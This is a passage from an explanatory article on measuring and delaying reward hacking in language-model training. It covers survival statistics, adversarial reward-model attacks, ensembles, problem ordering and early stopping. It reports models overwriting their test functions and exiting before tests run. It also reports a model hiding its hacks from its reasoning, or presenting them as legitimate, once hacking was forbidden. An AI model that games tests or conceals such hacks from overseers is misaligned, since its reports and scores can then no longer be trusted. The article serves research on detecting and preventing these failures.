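In the worked example, the unprotected runs fail anywhere between steps 60 and 180, even though their settings are identical. If the researcher had only one run per group, the protected run would fail first in six of the 100 possible pairs. In one of those six, the unprotected run fails at step 180 and the protected run at step 110, which would suggest that the measure brings failure forward by 70 steps. In another possible pair, the unprotected run fails at step 60 and the protected run lasts past step 400, which would suggest a delay of more than 340 steps.

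With all ten runs per group included, the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The log-rank test compares the failures in each group with the number expected if the measure made no difference, given how many runs were still going at each step. About 12 of the 16 failures would then be expected in the protected group, because its runs stayed at risk for longer, but only six occurred there. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The share of protected runs that survives to step 400 is much less certain, because four survivors out of ten are compatible with a true share from 12 to 74 percent.

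Real training also varies between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless, general-purpose questions and answers, which can accidentally weaken their safeguards. They repeated each run with five seeds, using the same data and settings. After four passes through one dataset, the share of 440 unsafe requests that a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. With a failure threshold of 0.8, the seed alone could determine whether the model counted as having failed at that point.

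Some of that range comes from random sampling rather than training. Fraser and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so the same model can score differently when tested twice. If the five models had been equally harmful, sampling 440 answers from each would typically produce a range of about 0.05 at most. The observed range of 0.09 is nearly twice that, but it is the most extreme case they found. To separate the effects of training and sampling, a researcher can test each model several times or remove the randomness from its answers.

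### Three ways to reduce hacking

A safety measure can reduce the number of failures in a test by delaying them, making them rarer, or both. The constant-growth model, in which each training step multiplies the odds of a hack by the same factor, helps separate three effects.

- **A lower starting rate adds a fixed delay.** With a growth rate of r = 0.1, cutting the starting odds tenfold adds ln(10)/0.1 = 23 steps. The delay is 23 steps whatever the failure threshold.
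- **Slower growth multiplies the time to failure.** Halving r doubles it, so a run that would have failed at step 500 would last until step 1,000.
- **A lower final level makes hacks rarer at any time.** Suppose that the share of hacks is always 40 percent of what it would be without the measure. It levels off at 40 percent and never reaches the 50 percent threshold.

The table starts from a hack share of 0.1 percent.

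| Effect of the measure | Onset at 50% threshold | Hack share at step 100 | Hack share at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 96% | 100% |
| Starting rate cut tenfold | 92 | 69% | 100% |
| Growth rate halved | 138 | 13% | 96% |
| Share cut to 40% throughout | never | 38% | 40% |

At step 100, halving the growth rate appears to reduce hacking the most, but by step 200 it has made almost no difference to the hack share. A lower hack rate at a single step is therefore weak evidence that a measure makes hacking rarer.

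Onset also depends on the threshold here. With a threshold of 10 percent, the measure that cuts the share throughout would move onset only from step 47 to step 58, which would look like a short delay.

In the ten-run example, pairing the failures in the two groups in order, earliest with earliest, gives delays of 50, 60, 70, 100, 130 and 180 steps. A fixed delay would be about the same for each pair. The ratios are not constant either, rising from 1.8 to 2.8. If the measure had multiplied every time to failure by 2.4, the ratio of the medians, only one protected run should have lasted past step 400, but four did. The measure may have prevented hacking in some runs and delayed it in the others, although with so few runs chance could explain some of the pattern.

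### Whether the survivors would ever fail

Medical statisticians separate these possibilities with a mixture cure model, which assumes that a share π of patients will never have the event. The survival curve is then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t),

where Sᵤ(t) is the survival curve of the patients who will eventually have it. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, use such a model to study which factors make a cure more likely and which only prolong survival. Raising π corresponds to preventing failure in more runs, while stretching Sᵤ only delays it.

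Censored runs look the same whether they would have failed later or never. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, explain that a survival curve that levels off suggests a cure only if the study has lasted long enough. In the ten-run example, the curve stays at 40 percent from step 280 to step 400, which could mean that 40 percent of protected runs never hack. The results also fit a curve on which every run eventually hacks, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/250)²), where 28 percent survive to step 400 and 9 percent to step 800.

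Formal tests can fail to distinguish a later failure from a rarer one. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients whose survival curve levelled off at 55 to 60 percent. The data passed standard tests for a plateau and for a long enough study. But every patient would eventually have had the event. The curve had levelled off because the hazard rose and fell in waves and the study ended during a lull. A longer study found a new plateau at about 25 percent, which also passed the tests. Training could plausibly have such lulls. *SimHack* found that changing the order and choice of training problems can markedly change how hacking develops, so a run might look safe until it reaches problems on which hacking is rewarded.

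Yuen and Musta propose that a study is long enough if no more than, say, 1 percent of those who will eventually have the event have it after the study ends. Applying this standard requires some idea of how late a failure could occur. Doctors can draw on long experience. Cipriani and colleagues report that doctors consider more than 95 percent of patients with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, who go five years without a relapse to be cured. Researchers have no comparable record for reward hacking, so the most direct check is to keep training the runs that have not failed.

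### Easier problems and a longer test

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this for one way of reducing hacking, which is to train on easier problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding tasks with a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tests its answers. Before training, the model could solve about 20 percent of the problems in the hard dataset and 49 percent of those in the easy one. They ran each condition with ten seeds for 400 steps and counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers.

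Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard problems hacked, but only six of the ten on the easy problems did. On the easy problems, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average (p < 0.001). If that average covers only the runs that hacked, it omits the four easy-problem runs that went longest without hacking and understates the delay, just as dropping the unfailed runs did in the worked example.

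Wong and colleagues suggest that easier problems help because training has more correct answers to reward. Their method samples 16 answers to each problem and scores each answer by how far its reward is above the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Higher scores mean stronger reinforcement. Suppose one answer is a hack that earns full reward, and wrong answers earn nothing. The hack scores 1.7 if three other answers are correct but only 1.0 if seven are, so training reinforces it less when more answers are correct.

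This could slow hacking without preventing it. To test this, Wong and colleagues continued all the easy runs to 800 steps. Hacking rates on a common set of test problems barely changed in any run, and the average was the same. If hacking had been equally likely at every step, with 60 percent of runs hacking in the first 400, each of the four remaining runs would have had a 60 percent chance of hacking in the next 400. The chance that none of the four would hack would be 0.4⁴, or about 3 percent. The result therefore supports a reduction in how many runs hack, as well as a delay in those that do.

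Moya and colleagues showed that hacking tends to reinforce itself once it becomes common, which may explain why runs with the same settings end up so differently. A run that happens to learn correct solutions before that point might settle into solving the problems honestly.

Even if none of the four runs hacks in 400 more steps, the true chance of hacking over that period could be as high as 53 percent per run (at 95 percent confidence). The difference between six and ten hacking runs is not conclusive by itself, because all four non-hacking runs would land in the easy group about 4 percent of the time even if difficulty had no effect.

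Wong and colleagues' definition of a hacking run also makes some of the delay hard to interpret. A run counts as hacking only if hacks outnumber correct answers. The model gives more correct answers to easy problems, so a run on easy problems needs a higher share of hacks to count. In the constant-growth model, moving the threshold from 20 to 49 percent adds about 13 steps if r = 0.1, but 67 steps if r = 0.02. The hacking rates after training don't have this problem, because both groups are tested on the same problems.

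The experiment covers one model with four billion parameters. Wong and colleagues lacked the budget to extend the other runs, which included runs on a dataset of medium difficulty and runs with monitors that penalized suspected hacks. It is unknown whether hacking in those runs would have stayed rare or only started later.

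## Testing how long training runs before reward hacking

Bukharin and colleagues measured how long training could run before reward hacking began because they considered this "the only known reliable way" to quantify how robust a reward model is. A reward model is robust if its scores remain accurate when a language model trains against them.

The usual alternative is to measure accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy is a poor guide to hacking. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, the adversarially trained reward model scored 83.99 and the ordinary one 83.29, although training against the first lasted two to three times as long before hacking began. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy within a set typically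 varied by less than a percentage point. Yet when two models with different seeds in pretraining (the initial training on general text) each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Time to hacking is a weak measure in one respect: it depends on much more than the reward model. The learning rate, the drift penalty and the order of the training problems all affect it, as does the judge used to determine when quality has fallen. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and the other PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen this data. Judging with PaLM 2 revealed more hacking, so a test that relied on the first judge could report a longer time to failure for the same run.

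### How Adv-RM finds bad answers

The technique that Bukharin and colleagues tested, Adv-RM, searches for answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. In their synthetic experiment, a large reward model stands in for human judgement, and the two smaller ones differ only in the order of their training data. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a language model, the attacker, by reinforcement learning. If the target reward model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns the target's score minus λ times the other reward model's score. Otherwise it gets a large penalty.
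2. Keep the answers that beat this average and on which the two reward models disagree far more than usual (at least 1.96 standard deviations above their typical disagreement).
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer, mark the attacker's answer as rejected, add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new reward model and repeat. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

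The experiments used values of λ between 8 and 12. Suppose λ is 10 and the average score is 0. An answer that scores 2 from the target and 1.5 from the other model earns the attacker 2 − (10 × 1.5) = −13. An answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 1 − (10 × −2) = 21. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target scores slightly above average and the other model scores very low. Without the requirement that the target's score beat the average, the attack never succeeded, presumably because the attacker then wrote bad answers that both models scored low.

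No human checks whether the answers marked as rejected are bad. The method relies on disagreement as a sign of low quality, which works only when the disagreement is large. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers and −0.05 among ordinary answers.

The attacks also worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 79 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the reward model. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. AI judges could be much less reliable than humans. For another reward model, humans confirmed 83 percent of the attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent.

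### Whether the delay justifies the cost

With real preference data, a language model trained against an ordinary reward model performed best around step 80. With Adv-RM, the model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps, but its best performance hardly changed. In the synthetic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues report only a small improvement in the best case and say that the benefit was mostly resistance to hacking.

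Conventional training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the language model. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672, mainly because each round includes training an attacker, which takes about as many GPU-hours as training the language model.

A developer who can tell when quality peaks can stop an ordinary run there and get almost as good a model with a third of the compute Adv-RM uses. Adv-RM's main benefit is a margin for error, since a developer who misses the peak by 50 steps loses less quality. That margin could justify the extra compute when evaluation is slow or unreliable, especially if the reward model is reused. If five language models train against the same reward model, Adv-RM raises the total from 992 to 1,440 GPU-hours, an increase of 45 percent, compared with 200 percent for a single model.

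A developer should also consider RRM, an earlier and simpler method that adds answers to unrelated prompts as extra training examples and needs no attacker. Bukharin and colleagues found it a strong competitor, though training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. More adversarial data is unlikely to increase Adv-RM's advantage, because performance got worse beyond about 1,000 examples and a third round added little.

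The evidence for the delay is also thin, because the synthetic results come from three random seeds per method. Even if all three protected runs outlasted all three unprotected ones, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20.

### Earlier attempts with several reward models

Before Adv-RM, researchers had tried to slow hacking by scoring each answer with several reward models, called an ensemble, so that one model's mistake would matter less. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine five scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four reward models score a bad answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a better answer 1.5. The bad answer wins on average, 2 to 1.5, but loses if only the lowest score counts. It also loses if the disagreement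 penalty is half the variance, which lowers its score to 0.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, no hacking appeared during the 3,000 steps of training. They concluded that the combination "successfully prevents" hacking, but the runs show only that any hacking would have started after step 3,000. With a single reward model, eliminating hacking required a drift penalty 20 times as large, and performance suffered.

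They also tested a method without training, in which the language model writes n answers and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring one. With the cautious rules, they saw no decline in quality up to 12,500 answers. But the distance from the starting model grows slowly with n. It is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is only 8.4 for 12,500 answers, and extending the test by one more unit would take about 2.7 times as many answers.

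Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a larger reward model, as Coste and colleagues had, and reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles. Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds, because their mistakes then overlapped less, but all members still made some of the same mistakes. About 8 percent of the answers in the chat preference data were formatted as lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50 percent of the language model's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

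*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically. Each reward model's score is, roughly, the true quality plus a bias shared by all the models and an error of its own. Averaging five models makes the typical size of the individual errors about 2.2 times smaller (the square root of five), but the shared bias stays the same. The paper proves that training against a growing ensemble converges on the behaviour that is best under the biased reward. An ensemble can therefore delay or prevent hacks that depend on one model's mistake, but it offers no protection against hacks that exploit the shared bias.

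Adv-RM has the same limitation. If both reward models wrongly give an answer a high score, they don't disagree about it, so the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this. The reward model may therefore still have had flaws when their attack failed after two rounds.

### Counting edits instead of training steps

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* measures robustness with an automated attacker instead of a reinforcement learning run. The attacker edits a rejected answer until it outscores the better one, trying 256 candidate edits at each step. The test counts how many steps this takes, up to 512. The defence combines several kinds of adversarial training, including training with typos, word swaps and inserted sentences. The table gives the results for reward models.

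| Type of edit | Success rate, ordinary | Success rate, defended | Average steps, ordinary | Average steps, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Swaps that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The paper records a failed attack as 512 steps, the maximum allowed, so the average is a mean up to a fixed horizon and understates how long the defended model would last. The average also combines longer successful attacks with more failed ones. For typos, it rose from 98 steps against the ordinary model to 276 against the defended one. Successful attacks alone took about 68 and 136 steps on average, so the defence doubled their length, and the rest of the increase came from attacks that ran out of steps. The paper warns that a smaller limit can make robustness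 look misleadingly strong.

Counting edits is quicker than waiting for reward hacking, but the delay depends heavily on the attack. The defence multiplied the average number of edits by about 2.8 for typos and by 1.7 for swaps that fit the context. A language model in training is another kind of attacker, and it can rewrite a whole answer. The table doesn't show how many training steps an extra hundred edits would add.

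The paper's reinforcement learning test doesn't record when hacking starts, so we don't know whether the defended reward models delayed it, or by how much. The paper does report that language models trained against the defended reward models drifted less from their starting point, though this could just mean they learned more slowly. An AI judge also preferred their answers (46.5 to 42.5 percent in one comparison, with the rest tied), which suggests that the defended reward models gave better guidance.

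Bukharin and colleagues' claim is therefore only partly right. Time to hacking is the most direct test because it uses the attacker that matters, the policy being trained, but the result depends on the whole training run. Attack tests can isolate the reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues propose their own attack as a second measure of robustness. However, resisting that attack is weak evidence of robustness in a reward model already trained against it.

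### Predicting onset before training

*SimHack* shows how much the rest of the training setup matters. It includes 325 training runs on programming problems, using the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3. In 305 runs, the loophole lets the model write its own tests. In the other 20, a program can earn full reward by passing only the examples printed in the problem. The researchers varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total.

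Because testing every recipe this way takes a lot of compute, SimHack simulates training instead. It starts from the untrained model's answers to each problem and estimates the share that are correct, hacks or neither. At each simulated step, it draws imaginary answers to the next problems from these shares and compares their rewards. It then adjusts the shares for every problem, since learning to hack on one can encourage hacking on others. It uses a few real reference runs to set the size of these adjustments. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of when hacking begins.

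The main test used ten reference runs of the small model to predict when reward hacking would begin in the larger one under eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. The simulator also ranked the recipes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85.

Predictions from five real runs of the same recipe had an average error of 23.5 percent, about twice SimHack's 11.3 percent. However, the test inflates the error for real runs. Each recipe had ten runs, which the researchers repeatedly split into five for making a prediction and five for checking it. If the first five happen to hack early, the other five are the later ones, so the prediction is too early. A prediction equal to the centre of all ten runs would have roughly half the error, or about 12 percent. SimHack's error is therefore about as low as this test can show, but it doesn't mean that a simulation is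 more informative than real training.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

If hacking never reaches 50 percent, *SimHack* sets the onset to the last step of the run, T. This rule probably explains why the error for one of the eight recipes was exactly zero, both for the simulator and for the five real runs. That recipe had less than half the usual learning rate. Most likely none of its real runs reached the threshold, so every recorded onset was T, and nearly all of the simulated ones were too. SimHack correctly predicted that hacking would not reach 50 percent by the end of the run, but this doesn't show how well it can predict when hacking will reach that level. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for the simulator and 26.9 percent for the real runs.

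The rule doesn't distort the median as long as more than half of the runs hack. Otherwise, it can hide differences between orders. Suppose T is 200 and the usual order of problems leads to hacking at step 80. An order that delays hacking to step 300 would get a recorded onset of 200, which is a delay of 150 percent instead of 275. An order that prevented hacking would also get 150 percent. Marking runs that reach step T without hacking as censored, and reporting how many there were, would avoid the problem.

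The rule also matters for the paper's most practical result. The researchers used SimHack to screen possible problem orders and chose four that they had designed. They then trained real models on these and on four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Onset was 96.6 percent later on average with the chosen orders than with the standard ones. Before onset, the models trained on the chosen orders also produced slightly more correct solutions without hacking (a relative gain of 4.7 percent). If some of the chosen orders, but none of the standard ones, had a median at T, the true delay is longer than 96.6 percent.

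The choice of comparison, however, may make the delay look larger. The delay is measured against an average over four standard orders, some of which bring hacking forward. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. A developer who already uses a random order needs to know the delay relative to that order alone, which may be smaller.

The result for easiest-first training seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduce hacking, but both results make sense if hard problems lead to hacking. An easiest-first order leaves the hard problems until the end, when correct answers become rare and little besides hacking earns reward.

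SimHack is worth the compute mainly when there are many recipes to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 each. But the simulator also needs the larger model's initial behaviour. To measure this, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, as many as 17 average training runs produce, though without the compute needed to update the weights. The method also requires a detector that can label the hacks, and a hack that the small model never learns would not appear in the reference runs.

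### Forbidding hacks and removing examples of them

A developer can also try to change how the model approaches training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models individually before studying how hacks spread between AI agents that share code, the main subject of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The training prompt described three ways to cheat the automated tests, such as ending the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Its five versions ranged from asking the model to cheat to forbidding it. One prohibition told the model to solve problems normally and "not resort to reward hacks".

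Over 500 training steps, the prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but all four models still learned to hack. Almost every solution that passed the tests was a hack. The conditions were unfavourable. The problems were so hard that the models almost never solved one honestly, so hacking was nearly the only way to earn the main reward, and the prompt explained how to hack.

The prohibitions also made hacking harder to detect. With a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B openly described the trick in its reasoning for 97.7 percent of its hacks, but after training with the instruction not to hack, it did so for none. It either left the trick out or presented it as legitimate, sometimes as a way to prevent cheating. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning to tell when hacking began would have concluded that the prohibition worked. Hu and colleagues avoided this error by running each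 solution through a second, stricter set of tests.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Countdown-Code* by removing examples of hacking before reinforcement learning began. Their task is a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model must return one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. To prepare models for the game, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of these contained hacks, although no one had told o4-mini to cheat.

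That small share was enough to make several models start hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96 percent of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the hacked examples and repeated the training, the model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout. It solved about 78 percent of the problems, more than under any other measure they tried.

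Written prohibitions had a different effect in this game than in Hu and colleagues' experiment. They held the rate of hacking below 20 percent, but the share of correct answers fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40 percent with the milder one.

Deleting the examples mostly avoided creating a problem, though it looks more like prevention than anything else in these experiments. The same model did not learn to hack when it went straight to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. But two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested did learn to hack that way, and deleting examples can't help models that learn to hack without them. Hu and colleagues found that hacking emerged in all four of their models after earlier training on documents about the testing environment, even when the prompt didn't mention hacking.

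Removing only some of the examples of hacking may only delay it. In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them hacks. In all three small models they tested, hacking started later with 5 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, it still climbed to about 80 percent at every share, so the smaller share only delayed it. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and at 45 to 52 percent with the larger ones, so the smallest share also made hacking less frequent.

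The run without any hacked examples was also too short to rule out rare hacks. Based on the reported settings, it lasted about 470 to 625 steps and produced roughly 120,000 to 160,000 answers, so a hack that occurs in one in a million answers would probably not have appeared.

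## Stopping training before the failure appears

If a safety measure only delays a failure, a developer can still prevent the failure by stopping training before it begins. This works if the developer controls how long training lasts, can tell in time that the failure is close or has just started, and has kept a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before it started.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that met all of these conditions. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, staff noticed that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these behaviors, then changed the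 training environments and resumed training. Without those changes, the model would probably have learned the same behaviors again because they would still have earned reward.

### Robustness that peaks and then declines

Early stopping means ending training before further training makes the result worse. Researchers had studied it in neural networks for about 30 years when *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed how much it matters for adversarial training. Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on new images for as long as they train, so developers tend to train them for as long as possible. In adversarially trained classifiers, however, the robust error, which is the share of new images a classifier gets wrong when an attacker slightly alters the pixels, fell for a while and then rose.

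| Image dataset | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Basic adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, did just as well as TRADES, a newer method whose reported robust error of 43.4 percent on CIFAR-10 had looked like a large improvement. TRADES also depended on stopping early, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6 percent. They tried several other remedies, such as penalizing large weights and blanking out parts of the images, but none did better on its own than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with a large set of extra images was clearly better, at 40.2 percent.

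Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images makes the result look better than it is, because some of that score is luck. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training images and using only those to decide when to stop. With a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a test error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test images.

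Early stopping can only find the best point in a run, and sometimes even that point is worse than leaving the safety measure out. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) trained classifiers on 20 images and stopped each run at its best point. The adversarially trained classifiers still had a higher robust error (33.5 percent) than the ordinary ones (29.1 percent).

### The same curve with reward models

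Rice and colleagues knew the correct label of every image, so they could measure the failure at each checkpoint. Developers who train against a reward model rarely have a comparable way to check their results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

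They plotted these scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model chooses equally often between two answers, and the trained model picks the first one nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the two models behaved identically, it would be zero. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score during reinforcement learning closely followed

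R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how much quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and at a higher level.

The formula also shows how much quality is lost by stopping at the wrong time. Quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At x times that distance, the model has x(1 − ln x) of the peak gain, whatever the values of α and β. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85 percent of the gain, while going twice as far keeps only 61 percent. At about 2.7 times the distance, the gain is gone. In these runs d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so similar figures should hold for steps. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should lean towards stopping early.

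The formula does not hold when the trained model is still very close to the starting model. Gao and colleagues also warn that it may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found the same basic pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward model's score rose continuously but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. In their method, a language model looks for new bad behaviours during training and writes penalties for them, which allowed training to continue for longer.

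### Whether a distance penalty can replace stopping

The usual drift penalty reduces the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that changing the size of this penalty made no difference to the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalized model just ended up closer to the start. They call the effect "akin to early stopping", since a developer could have got the same quality by halting an unpenalized run at that distance. They add that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the settings of the training run), most of which they had left at their defaults.

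Later experiments suggest that this caveat matters. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) stopped all their runs early, with and without a penalty. Their largest model beat a reference answer 52.8 percent of the time with the penalty and 44.2 percent without it. These results should have been similar if the penalty did only what early stopping can do. Part of the gap may come from tuning, since they tried several penalty strengths and kept the best.

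In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), training with an ordinary reward model gave better results with early stopping based on a reward-hacking detector than with a KL penalty.

These results are easier to reconcile if distance is only a rough guide to where the reward model can be trusted, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues. A model can move far without trouble if its answers still resemble the reward model's training data, but even a short move can take it to unfamiliar answers where the scores mean little. In the paper's experiments, quality began to fall at a shorter distance under a KL penalty than under a method that tracks which answers the reward model's training data covers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls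 the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without fixing the reward.

How much the penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems. When another AI judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5 percent accuracy to 1.9 percent without the penalty, but reached 55.5 percent with it. When a fixed rule checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 percent without the penalty and only 44.2 percent with it. Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty for rewards based on fixed rules. For training on human preferences, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated) describes the penalty as still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

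### Stopping without waiting for a failure

All of these methods need a way to measure true quality or find a good penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that instead needs an upper limit on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true reward.

The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward gives a value to each action in each situation. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so both can be drawn as arrows, and the difference between two rewards can be measured as the angle between their arrows. The angle is zero if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

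Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and φ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is currently changing the policy. The proxy reward then grows in proportion to cos φ. In the worst case, the true reward lies a further θ away and grows in proportion to cos(φ + θ). That is positive only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as

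cos φ > sin θ.

Training should stop when this condition no longer holds. At first the policy can move almost straight towards higher proxy reward, so φ is small. Then it runs into limits, because no policy can take an action more than 100 percent of the time, and each time training has to change direction, φ grows. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop once a change in the policy raises proxy reward less than half as much as a change of the same size in the ideal direction would.

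Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for an exit. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule, but never fell with it. Stopping so cautiously lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

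Stopping early gives up a lot of reward because the rule halts training before any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could start to fall. The actual true reward would usually have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly when avoiding a decline is essential.

The guarantee also depends on the developer's estimate of the angle θ. If the real angle is larger, the decline can be as bad as with no rule at all. An overestimate is safer because it only stops training sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind the reward. For a language model, the developer would also have to use samples to estimate how often the model takes each action, which they say may be resource-intensive and noisy.

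### Choosing a stopping step from earlier runs

A developer who has already trained several models with the same recipe can instead choose a stopping point based on when those models began to fail. In the ten-run example, the unprotected runs began hacking between steps 60 and 180. If training stops at step 90, five of the ten runs have already failed. If it stops just before step 70, only one has, and stopping just before step 60 ends training before any of them fail.

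A new run could still fail earlier than all ten. If it follows the same recipe, it is as likely as any of the others to be the earliest of the eleven, so the chance is 1 in 11, or 9 percent. In general, the chance that a new run fails before the kth earliest failure in n previous runs is k/(n + 1). Stopping just before step 70, the second-earliest onset, therefore carries a risk of up to 18 percent. To bring the risk down to 1 percent by stopping before the earliest onset, the developer would need 99 previous runs.

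The safety measure also looks less impressive by this standard. The earliest protected run failed at step 110, so a developer who accepts a 9 percent risk can train for 109 steps with the measure and 59 without it. That is a gain of only 50 steps, whereas the measure delays the median failure by 130 steps, from step 90 to step 220. The earliest failures matter most for deciding when to stop, and they are harder to predict than the median. *SimHack* also predicted the step by which 20 percent of runs would have hacked. Its error score for this prediction was only slightly better than that of five real runs (7.9 against 8.3 percent), whereas its error for the median was less than half as large as theirs.

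The developer can watch each run and go back to an earlier checkpoint when hacking starts, instead of fixing the stopping step in advance. With a checkpoint every 20 steps and a perfect detector, the unprotected runs would keep 86 steps of training on average, compared with 59 under the fixed limit.

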